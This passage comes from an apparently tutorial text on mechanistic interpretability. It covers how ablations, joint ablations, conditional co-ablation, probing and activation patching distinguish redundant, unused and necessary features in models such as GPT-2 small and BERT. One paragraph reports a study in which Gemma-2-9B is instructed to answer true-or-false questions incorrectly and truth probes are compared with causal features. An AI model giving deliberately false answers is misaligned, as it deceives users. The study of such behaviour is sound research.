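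| OR | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Additive | 5 | 5 + 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 + 5 |

The interaction depends on the later step that reads the components as well as on the components themselves. E and F, the two copies of bit one, have an interaction of 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 points if the later step can read the bit from either copy, but 50 − 50 − 50 = −50 points if its threshold is so high that it needs both. A negative interaction therefore doesn't rule out duplicated information.

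### Removing and restoring

Most automatic methods for finding circuits remove connections from a working run. If X and Y form an OR arrangement, removing X changes nothing, so a search that tests connections one at a time discards X. With X gone, removing Y breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps Y. The resulting circuit includes only one of the two, and the order of testing determines which. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients can miss both, because a small change to either has no effect while the other is intact.

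A search that restores activations one at a time in a corrupted run has the opposite weakness. It finds both members of an OR arrangement, since restoring either one is enough to recover the answer. But it may find only part of an AND arrangement, because restoring one member does nothing while the other is still corrupted.

Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search. They classified connections found only by removing as AND, those found only by restoring as OR, and those found by both as additive. This classification requires the two searches to be about equally strict. If one keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections will appear in only one list and be mislabeled. They therefore kept about the same number of connections from each search.

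They tested the classification on GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task by removing one or two connections into the same receiver. In AND arrangements, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. In OR arrangements, removing one had little effect. In additive arrangements, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. OR arrangements mostly joined heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, while AND arrangements tended to join heads with different functions.

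The test used KL divergence, which makes additive effects hard to recognise. For small changes to the logits, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. If removing either of two independent components produces a divergence of 0.01, removing both can produce 0.04 if both removals shift the logits in the same direction. The interaction would then be 0.02, even though neither component backs up the other. Measuring the logit difference instead largely avoids this problem.

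Circuits are also less repeatable when the search misses OR arrangements. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between the resulting circuits. With 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, when the search learned which connections to keep, circuits found only by removing differed by about 90 more connections than circuits found by both methods. The gap was about 22 when the search tested connections one at a time. One would expect this if each search picks one of several interchangeable routes. However, the combined circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour more faithfully, since one member of an OR arrangement is enough to reproduce it.

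### Conditional co-ablation

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing every pair takes 10,296 joint ablations, and these tests can still miss redundancy. Suppose three components carry the same bit of information and any one of them is enough. Removing one or two changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The network's dependence on that bit shows only when all three are removed.

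In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Zhiren Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting with a set of components, S, that the researcher already suspects of having backups. They remove all of S and look for other components that have become more important. They test each candidate u as follows.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Remove u alone and record the change, δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
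3. Remove S and record the new logits, z(S). These serve as a second baseline for all candidates.
4. Remove u as well as S and record the further change, δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u).
5. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

score(u) = size of δ(u | S) − size of δ(u)

To measure the size of a change v, they use a weighted variance:

size(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

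Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. The measure does not change when all logits shift equally, since such a shift leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

We can apply the same steps to the XOR network with S = {B1}, using accuracy instead of logits. Removing B2 has no effect on accuracy in the intact network but lowers it by 40 points once B1 is gone, so B2 scores 40. C scores zero. Removing A lowers accuracy by 50 points in the intact network and by 40 once B1 is gone, so A scores −10. These scores equal the interactions in the first table.

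When S has several members, δ(u | S) − δ(u) combines all of u's interactions with them. For S = {s, t}, it equals

interaction(u, s) + interaction(u, t) + interaction(u, s, t)

The last term is the part of the three-way effect that the pairs don't explain. Gong and colleagues prove that the equality holds exactly for sets of any size. For three name movers and 141 candidate heads, their method needs 283 model evaluations beyond the intact run. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 evaluations and leave out the three-way terms.

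### Why single-component scores can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are indistinguishable from irrelevant components when we score each component separately in the intact model. Their example has a main route, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Let q be 1 when the main route is present and 0 when it is missing. Both b and n have an activation of 1, and the network's logits are

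z = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is the change in the logits that supports the right answer.

When the main route is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so removing b or n has no effect. The output's derivative with respect to b, (1 − q)w, is also zero. The two components therefore have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, so any score computed from these three numbers is the same for both.

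Once the main route is missing, the bracket equals b, so removing b now deletes w, while removing n still has no effect. This is the same problem as B2 and C, extended to scores that use activations and gradients.

The proof doesn't cover information about relationships between components. For example, a researcher could check whether a head tends to be active at the same time as the name movers. The proof also considers a backup that has no effect at all in the intact model, but real backups may have some effect.

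### Finding the known backups in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested their method on the Mary and John task, using the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified. They used one sentence template and zero ablation, and the intact model had an average logit difference of 2.57. Single and joint removals gave the following drops:

| Heads removed | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
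| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single drops. For a random set of the same size, the joint drop was approximately equal to the sum. The excess comes from removing both groups together, since neither group alone has a joint drop larger than the sum of its single drops. Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. About half of the original margin remained with all eleven heads removed, so these heads don't account for everything that supports the right name.

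Next, the researchers ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked whether the known backups came near the top. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random.

| Basis for ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
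| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | 0.96 |

Comparing the model's states with and without its name movers works much better than looking only at the state without them, because the comparison discounts heads that were already important before the removal. A gradient-based version reached 0.938, so most of the benefit comes from using both states. But only four of the eight known backups appeared in the top eight heads, and about six in the top 20.

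The methods in the last two rows need no ablation but work about as well. They don't contradict the proof, because they use information about the name movers or the correct answer. The single-ablation result also suggests that the backups were not completely hidden. A score of 0.603 means they rank slightly above the middle on average, although Gong and colleagues describe them as near the bottom.

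### Wrong starting sets and frozen heads

Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change in the output. Starting from these sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40 on new prompts, so the known backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

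Rescaling by the normalization layers doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers fixed the normalization factors at their values from the intact model, the backups retained about 80% of their growth and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

A third control tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. After removing the name movers, the researchers froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond to the removal. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and an average of 0.27 for random heads, whose effects varied widely. But a set chosen by the best gradient-based score lowered it by 1.36 despite containing none of the known backups.

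Freezing can't distinguish a backup that starts adding to a logit from an opponent that stops subtracting from it. The two hypothetical networks from the discussion of self-repair show why. In both, a head adds 2.0 to a logit. Removing the head raises an idle backup's contribution from 0 to 1.3 in one network and a standing opponent's contribution from −1.3 to 0 in the other.

| Measurement | Idle backup | Standing opponent |
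|---|---|---|
| Drop from removing the head | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Drop from removing the later component | 0 | −1.3 |
| Joint drop | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Interaction | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Loss from freezing the later component | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Score, using squared logit changes | 1.69 | −1.69 |

The interaction and the freezing test give the same result for an idle backup and an opponent. Conditional co-ablation distinguishes them because, once the head is removed, ablating the backup has a larger effect than before, while ablating the opponent has no effect. The joint drop also distinguishes them, since it exceeds the drop from removing the head alone only when the other component is a backup.

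Both kinds of repair probably occur in GPT-2 small. Removing the name movers raised the known backups' direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11. The contribution of all other remaining heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, an increase of 1.16. Undiscovered backups may account for some of this second increase, but we would also expect it if the negative heads suppressed the right name less.

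### Recruited or already active

Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps instead of removing them at once. At each step, they ablated each of the eight known backups separately and averaged the resulting drops in the margin.

| Strength of name movers | Further drop from removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.047 |
| 75% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 25% | 0.090 |
| 0% | 0.104 |

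The steps are almost equal, so the backups' importance rises in a nearly straight line as the name movers weaken. This matches the pattern Ahmad and colleagues found for counterweights, and is evidence against a backup that switches on only when the name movers fail completely. As in their experiment, though, averaging could hide thresholds that differ between prompts or heads.

In the intact model, the backups already had about 45% of the effect they had after the name movers were removed. The other 55% appeared as the name movers weakened. The backups were therefore "recruited" only in the sense that they contributed more after the ablation. Because their effect is largest when the name movers are absent, they can also support the right name without them, unlike a component that always works against that name.

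### Evidence from other circuits and models

Only this circuit has known backup labels, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to estimate repair in other cases. They removed four groups of heads from GPT-2 small, using three prompt forms for each. The rank correlation between their score and each head's estimated repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so the method predicts individual heads' repair only weakly.

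They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on a copying task. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models. But removing those chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more damage in three of them, and the gradient-based score was slightly better on average across model families (6.86 times the random damage, compared with 6.70). These results show that conditional co-ablation finds important heads in other models, but not that it finds backups better than simpler methods do.

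### Sets that break a prediction and sets that produce it

Joint ablation also complicates the word "necessary", because a model may need at least one member of a set without needing any particular member. Suppose a network has three independent routes to an answer, each made of two components. The network can still produce the answer if a researcher keeps only the components of one route, so the smallest sufficient set has two components. To stop the answer, the researcher must remove one component from each route, so the smallest set whose removal breaks the behaviour has three.

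Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured both kinds of set in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. The components were single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads, 46,080 in total. For a typical prediction:

- 53 components accounted for 90% of the net contribution to the predicted token's logit
- removing 13 components changed the prediction
- eight components were enough to produce the same token when Oskin zeroed all other components at that position

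Oskin got the result for 13 components by removing components in order of their contribution until the prediction changed, so removing any one of them alone might not change it. Keeping the eight largest contributors, instead of the eight sufficient components, reproduced the token on only 7% of predictions, because many components stop working without the earlier components that supply their inputs. Keeping eight random components never reproduced it in 115 predictions.

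Different searches often found different sufficient sets. Oskin compared sets found by starting from the largest contributors with sets found by starting from random components. The paired sets shared about 31% of their combined members, and a fifth of the pairs shared none. Two sufficient sets with no common member suggest an OR arrangement, and Oskin interprets the results as evidence that many predictions are overdetermined.

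This is stronger evidence for overdetermination than Mueller had in 2024, but it isn't conclusive. The surviving components recompute their outputs after everything else at the position is set to zero, so they may use a route that is inactive in the intact model. The set sizes are also upper limits, because the search may have missed smaller sets.

### The number of possible combinations

Finding the smallest set with certainty requires testing every subset. A circuit with 13 connections has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets. One with 400 connections has 79,800 pairs, but its 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets are far too many to test.

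*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) made exhaustive tests possible by training models to use smaller circuits. The method repeatedly removes weak connections and trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining connections. On four tasks in eight models, it produced circuits with 3 to 1,976 connections.

Many of these connections matter together but have little effect alone. Typically, only 2.5–15% of a circuit's connections, depending on the task, lowered accuracy by at least five points when removed one at a time. Yet removing a whole circuit lowered accuracy from 99% to 52% on the Mary and John task, where chance is 50%, and from 100% to 0% on a copying task. Removing the same number of random connections left accuracy at 98% and 96%, respectively. Part of the gap between single and joint removals may again come from the accuracy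 curve.

Senthil Kumar also removed each pair of connections together in 48 circuits. Every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of its single effects, but not all such pairs are redundant. In circuits with at most eight connections, typically every connection was necessary by itself, which fits AND arrangements better than redundancy.

Senthil Kumar tested every subset of connections in 19 circuits that each had 13 or fewer. In 11 of them, no smaller subset performed the task well enough. Another circuit had 12 connections, although three were enough.

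These exact results apply to the condensed models, which were retrained to work through fewer connections. They usually gave the same answers as the originals, but the retraining may remove the redundancy that a researcher wants to study. In GPT-2 small, for example, the condensed circuit for the Mary and John task kept all three name movers but dropped three of the eight backups.

### Choosing a starting set and interpreting an excess

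Conditional co-ablation avoids testing all subsets, but the researcher must supply a good starting set. The set can be incomplete, since starting from one name mover instead of three in GPT-2 small still gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Unrelated heads are more of a problem, since adding four to the correct set lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74.

Removing components together can still miss exact redundancy if the set is incomplete. With three interchangeable copies, removing any two has no effect because the remaining one still produces the behaviour. Removing the third has an effect only once the other two are gone. Since each copy has zero effect when removed alone, the researcher can't use single ablations to choose a starting set. Restoring activations in a corrupted run may help, because each copy can then restore the behaviour by itself.

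A positive interaction, in which removing components together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, does not establish redundancy, because larger ablations can do extra damage for other reasons. Accuracy does not change linearly with the logit margin, so it can show this excess even when the components are independent. The shuffled nulls in Kousar and Zia's experiment also showed an excess. A convincing test measures logit margins, compares the excess with that of matched groups, and checks that removing the proposed backup does further damage once the original component is missing.

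A zero interaction is also limited evidence, because it applies only to the pairs of components the researcher tested. If the researcher had paired B2 only with A and C, both interactions would have been zero, and B2 would still have looked like an unused correlate.

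## Telling a redundant feature from one the model does not use

If removing a feature changes nothing, and removing it together with other features reveals no backup, the model may not use the feature. But the ablation may instead have left part of the feature in place, or the feature's effects may have cancelled out on the test data. Both problems are common enough that researchers have developed separate checks for them.

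### Two meanings of "spurious"

Researchers call both unused correlates and shortcut features spurious, but only removing a shortcut changes the model's answers. Accuracy can then fall or rise, depending on the test data.

Suppose a classifier with two equally common labels relies entirely on a shortcut that agrees with the label on a share s of inputs. Its accuracy is s. Without the shortcut it can only guess, so

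effect size = 100 × s − 50 points

The effect is 45 points if s = 0.95, zero if s = 0.5 and −45 points if s = 0.05. The zero is misleading because the removal lowers accuracy by 50 points on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and raises it by 50 points on the others. To distinguish a shortcut from an unused correlate on balanced data, a researcher has to look at these groups separately or count how many answers change.

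Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet18, an image classifier, to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The images came from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. The researchers varied how often the background in the training images was unusual for the bird, then tested the classifier on the same birds against both backgrounds.

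| Training images with the unusual background | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

With balanced training data, the background changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. When the background always matched the bird in training, the background changed accuracy by 65 points for landbirds and 72 for waterbirds. Even then, the classifier recognised some birds on the wrong background, so it had also learned something about the birds.

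### Reading a feature from activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a model's activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b from an activation vector h and predicts that the feature is present if the result is positive. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the feature is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations can recover it.

This doesn't show that the model uses the feature, because the model itself may never compute such a sum. In the XOR network, a probe could predict the label from component C better than chance, even though no later part takes C's activation as input.

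Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the feature. For example, a probe may memorise which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. To check for this, researchers use control tasks that assign labels to words at random. If the probe learns the random labels equally well, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents the feature.

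A probe that can use many dimensions may succeed at every layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe that used all 4,096 dimensions of Chameleon-7B could separate two types of task at any layer, because the tasks contained different words. The probe's success therefore didn't show where the distinction mattered, whereas intervening along a single direction had its largest effect at layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, the feature was decodable only in some layers, and intervening along one direction had no effect.

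### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined probing with ablation in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. For each of six linguistic properties, they altered the activations that BERT uses for its final prediction.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions the classifier relies on. For one direction w of length 1, this replaces h with h − (w·h)w.
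3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations and repeat, until it scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. BERT's original accuracy was about 94% because it could see the words it was predicting.

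| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
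| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes identified the starts and ends of phrases far better than chance, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information did much more harm than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase results alone show that removing a decodable property doesn't always harm predictions.

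The dependency result is weaker than its 87-point drop suggests. The procedure removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct dependency labels and retrained its prediction layer, but accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had deleted other information as well. When they removed coarse parts of speech instead, the same control restored accuracy to 97.3%.

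### Checking that the feature is gone

Researchers often project out only the first direction a probe finds. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can fail with a two-number example. Suppose the activation is h = (y, y), where y is the feature, and the probe reads only the first number. Projecting out that direction leaves (0, y), so the original probe fails, but a new probe can still read y from the second number. The model fails if it relies on the first copy and succeeds if it relies on the second, so neither outcome shows whether it needs y.

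Jiang tested this in small sequence models with four layers of 128 dimensions. The tasks included Parity, which asks whether a sequence has contained an odd number of 1s so far, and one that combines rearrangements of three objects. When Jiang removed one direction, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance, so this test alone could make the feature look unused. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, up to a limit of 100. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, the models lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with at most 3.9% when Jiang removed as many random directions.

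A probe trained before an ablation can't verify that the ablation removed a feature, because the probe may fail while the feature remains. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes this frozen probe from one retrained on the altered activations. After the study removed directions associated with a text's language, retrained probes could still identify the language. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), new probes still recovered whether a statement was true with 91–100% accuracy after an ablation at layer 24, and with 59–61% accuracy after some ablations at layer 32. The paper therefore draws no causal conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour.

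Fully removing a feature's linear information can require projecting out only a few directions. In the two-number example, projecting out (1, 1) deletes both copies at once. More generally, if a feature has two values, we can project out the difference between the average activations for each value. The averages are then equal in every remaining direction, and a logistic regression probe trained on the same data can do no better than predict the overall frequencies of the two values. This does less incidental damage than deleting most of a layer.

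If removing every linear trace of a feature harms the model more than a matched random removal does, the model needs something in the deleted directions, which may be the feature or a property correlated with it. If the removal doesn't harm the model and a retrained probe performs at chance, the model doesn't need the feature in linear form at that layer. Jiang found this in a Mamba model trained on Parity. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance is 50%), but the model still solved the task.

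Even this model may have used parity in a form that linear probes miss. Suppose one number in the activation is a random bit, and another is the XOR of that bit with y. The average activation is the same for both values of y, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a later nonlinear layer can recover y exactly.

### Decodable information with little effect

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, looked for unused information in a vision transformer that counts between one and ten black shapes. The model divides an image into patches and keeps one token for each, plus a CLS token that gathers information for the final answer. They took pairs of images that differed only in the number of shapes and copied the activations of single tokens from one image to the other.

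In the final layers, probes could read the count from a shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but copying the token didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count less accurately, but copying the token of a shape present in both images could change the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern across 20 image pairs.

The null result in the final layers is not strong evidence on its own that the model doesn't use the count there, because other tokens also contained the count and the researchers left most of them in place. The architecture is better evidence, because few layers remain at that point to move the count into the CLS token.

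Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token affected the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing information into the token. If so, later layers could have restored the original count after the intervention, which would make the count in the middle layers redundant. Copying the CLS token together with the shape tokens would test this.

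In a larger experiment, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features a probe reads with those that affect the model's output. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder to divide its activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

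Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer to 13–27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

This experiment shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. It doesn't show that the model makes no use of the probe-only features, since they still changed six times as many answers as random features did. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Some gap was likely anyway, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer.

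A decodable feature that correlates with an error may help prevent it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a 160-million-parameter language model at a stage of training when it preferred the right name less often than chance. One direction distinguished repeated names from new ones and seemed a plausible cause of the errors. Removing it made the model's performance worse, while removing random directions, or a direction fitted to shuffled labels, changed little. The researchers fitted and tested the direction on the same 300 prompts, so the effect size may not carry over to other prompts.

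### Removing a feature together with its substitutes

A feature may also have substitutes that a probe for it doesn't detect, such as correlated features that support the same answer. For example, a fairer test of the cryptographic-key feature in GPT-2 small would remove it together with the nine other features that separated failures from successes.

Le and colleagues' second experiment shows that, because of such substitutes, an ablation can have little effect even when the model uses the feature. They trained ResNet18 on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared on nearly half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Accuracy on malignant images was 57% without a patch and 37% with one inserted, so the classifier clearly used the patch. Disconnecting the last-layer neurons that responded mainly to the patch raised accuracy on malignant images with a patch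 to only 40%, because many remaining neurons responded to both the patch and the lesion.

Next, they trained a mask to select which of the network's weights to keep, using training data that excluded benign images with patches. The resulting network kept 80% of the weights.

| Test images | Original network | Reduced network |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 92% | 93% |
| Benign, patch | 99% | 93% |
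| Malignant, no patch | 57% | 49% |
| Malignant, patch | 37% | 45% |

The patch now made little difference to either class. (These figures come from the paper's chart, but its text gives 99% for both benign groups.) Average accuracy changed by only two or three points, so someone who looked only at the average might have thought the patch was unimportant. Accuracy on malignant images without a patch fell by 8 points, so the removed weights also carried useful information.

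An excess joint drop is evidence of redundancy under the same conditions as for pairs of components. Finding no excess drop rules out only the substitutes in the set.

### Inserting a feature where it is absent

A researcher can also test a feature by adding it to inputs that lack it. This means replacing the activation h with h + a·d, where d is the feature's direction and a is the strength. If the output changes in the expected way, later parts of the model can respond to the feature.

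This test can correct a mistaken conclusion that a feature is unused. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) examined whether question-answering models use sentence structure. The models encoded it redundantly, so standard probes wrongly suggested that they didn't use it. If an activation contains two copies of a feature and the probe uses only one, an edit based on the probe changes only that copy and won't affect a model that relies on the other. The researchers added dropout before the probe, hiding random parts of the activation during training so that the probe had to use both copies. Edits based on these probes did affect the models' answers, and adding information about sentence structure improved performance on difficult sentences without retraining.

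A null result from insertion is weaker evidence, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction or another route may already determine the answer. In the XOR network, inserting the wrong bit into B2 has no effect while B1 is working, so the researcher would have to remove B1 first to see an effect from B2. Scores from the intact model miss dormant backups for the same reason. A null result is therefore evidence only that the inserted form of the feature has no influence at that place while the other routes are active.

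### Breaking the correlation

The tests so far change the model's activations. Another approach is to change the test data so that the feature no longer predicts the label, as Le and colleagues did by placing the same birds on both backgrounds. If the model's answers match the feature when it conflicts with the label, the model uses the feature as a shortcut. If accuracy is the same whether or not they conflict, the answers don't depend on the feature for those inputs. The model might still use the background when the bird is hard to see.

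Breaking the correlation also makes ablations easier to interpret. If 95% of birds are on the matching background, a probe meant to detect the background can score 95% by detecting the type of bird instead. Removing the probe's direction would then harm bird recognition and make the background look important. On balanced data, the same probe would score 50%, which would reveal the mistake.

Sometimes a second model can provide the comparison. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) compared contaminated language models, which had seen benchmark questions in training, with clean models that had not. Patching 5,000 neurons, or 1.4% of those in Llama2-7B, lowered the contaminated model's accuracy to roughly the clean model's level and barely changed the clean model. We would expect this if the neurons supported memorised answers. Patching 20,000 neurons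 harmed both models, so the larger set probably included neurons that both needed.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

The opposite error is to conclude that a model uses a feature because intervening on it changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an intervention can create this effect by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. They patch an activation h along one direction v, of length 1, using the activation h′ from another input:

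patched h = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

In their example, a small network receives a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value is disconnected because it is not used to compute the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries x to the output.

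The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant values. If the original input is 1 and the other is 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along v adds (2, 2, 0) to the original values and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for an input of 5, although the patch leaves the only working route unchanged. The disconnected value supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant value passes it to the output.

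Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first and measured the share of the logit difference that patching removed. If patching removes more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
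| All activations of one MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the entire MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction, which can't influence the output by itself, eliminated most of this effect. Such directions are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so the output matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero.

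In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how the network represents information. They argue that the test can also rule out good explanations. In the small network, the third value does carry x, but the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part. They calculate that removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect.

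We get that 20% only if we patch with the shortened vector that remains. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the full effect returns. The same happens with the illusory direction, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden space and both remaining vectors point along it. The small network shows how a dormant pathway can affect the output, but we can't use it to check whether the test for dormant pathways is reliable.

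Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components may share one signal, and three effects of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall for fitting and testing each direction on a single pair of facts.

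The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues also found little sign that the MLP carries the information. When they repeated the name-order experiment, they changed about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP. Whatever we call the effect, it is poor evidence that the intact model uses the MLP direction, because replacing the whole layer with its natural activations from the other prompt doesn't reproduce it.

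This matters particularly for insertion tests, because dormant directions hardly vary across ordinary inputs, so a change along them takes the activation outside its natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) emphasises this problem. A researcher can compare the inserted activation with natural ones and also patch the whole component. If patching the single direction has an effect but patching the whole component does not, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. The component may also contain two active signals that normally cancel, in which case patching only one of them stops the cancellation.

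### Unused on which inputs, and with which substitutes?

We know C is unused in the XOR network because we can see that nothing reads it. In a trained network, nearly every component has some path to the output, so claims that a feature is unused usually rest on null results. Each result covers only the substitutes the researcher removed, and there are too many possible combinations to test them all.

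The choice of inputs also matters. Elazar and colleagues repeated their experiment with the word to be predicted hidden, as it is when BERT is trained. Removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it is in the opposite direction from the result with visible words. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The first experiment therefore supports the claim that BERT's final prediction doesn't need linearly decodable phrase boundaries when the word is visible, but it doesn't show that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries.

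## Why the cut-offs between labels are arbitrary, and what to report instead

Even after these checks, a researcher applying the three labels still has to decide how large a drop must be to count as large. The definition of an effect size doesn't set that threshold, and ordinary choices about units, sample size and prompts can move the same component from one label to another.

### One drop, three labels

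Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy from 90% to 81% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%. There are at least three ways to express the drop:

- in percentage points: 90 − 81 = 9
- as a share of the original accuracy: 9 / 90 = 10%
- as a share of the accuracy above chance: 9 / (90 − 50) = 22.5%

Suppose also, for illustration, that a value below 10 marks a spurious correlate, a value from 10 to 20 a redundant feature, and a value above 20 a necessary one. Each calculation then gives the component a different label. One could also report that the error rate nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%.

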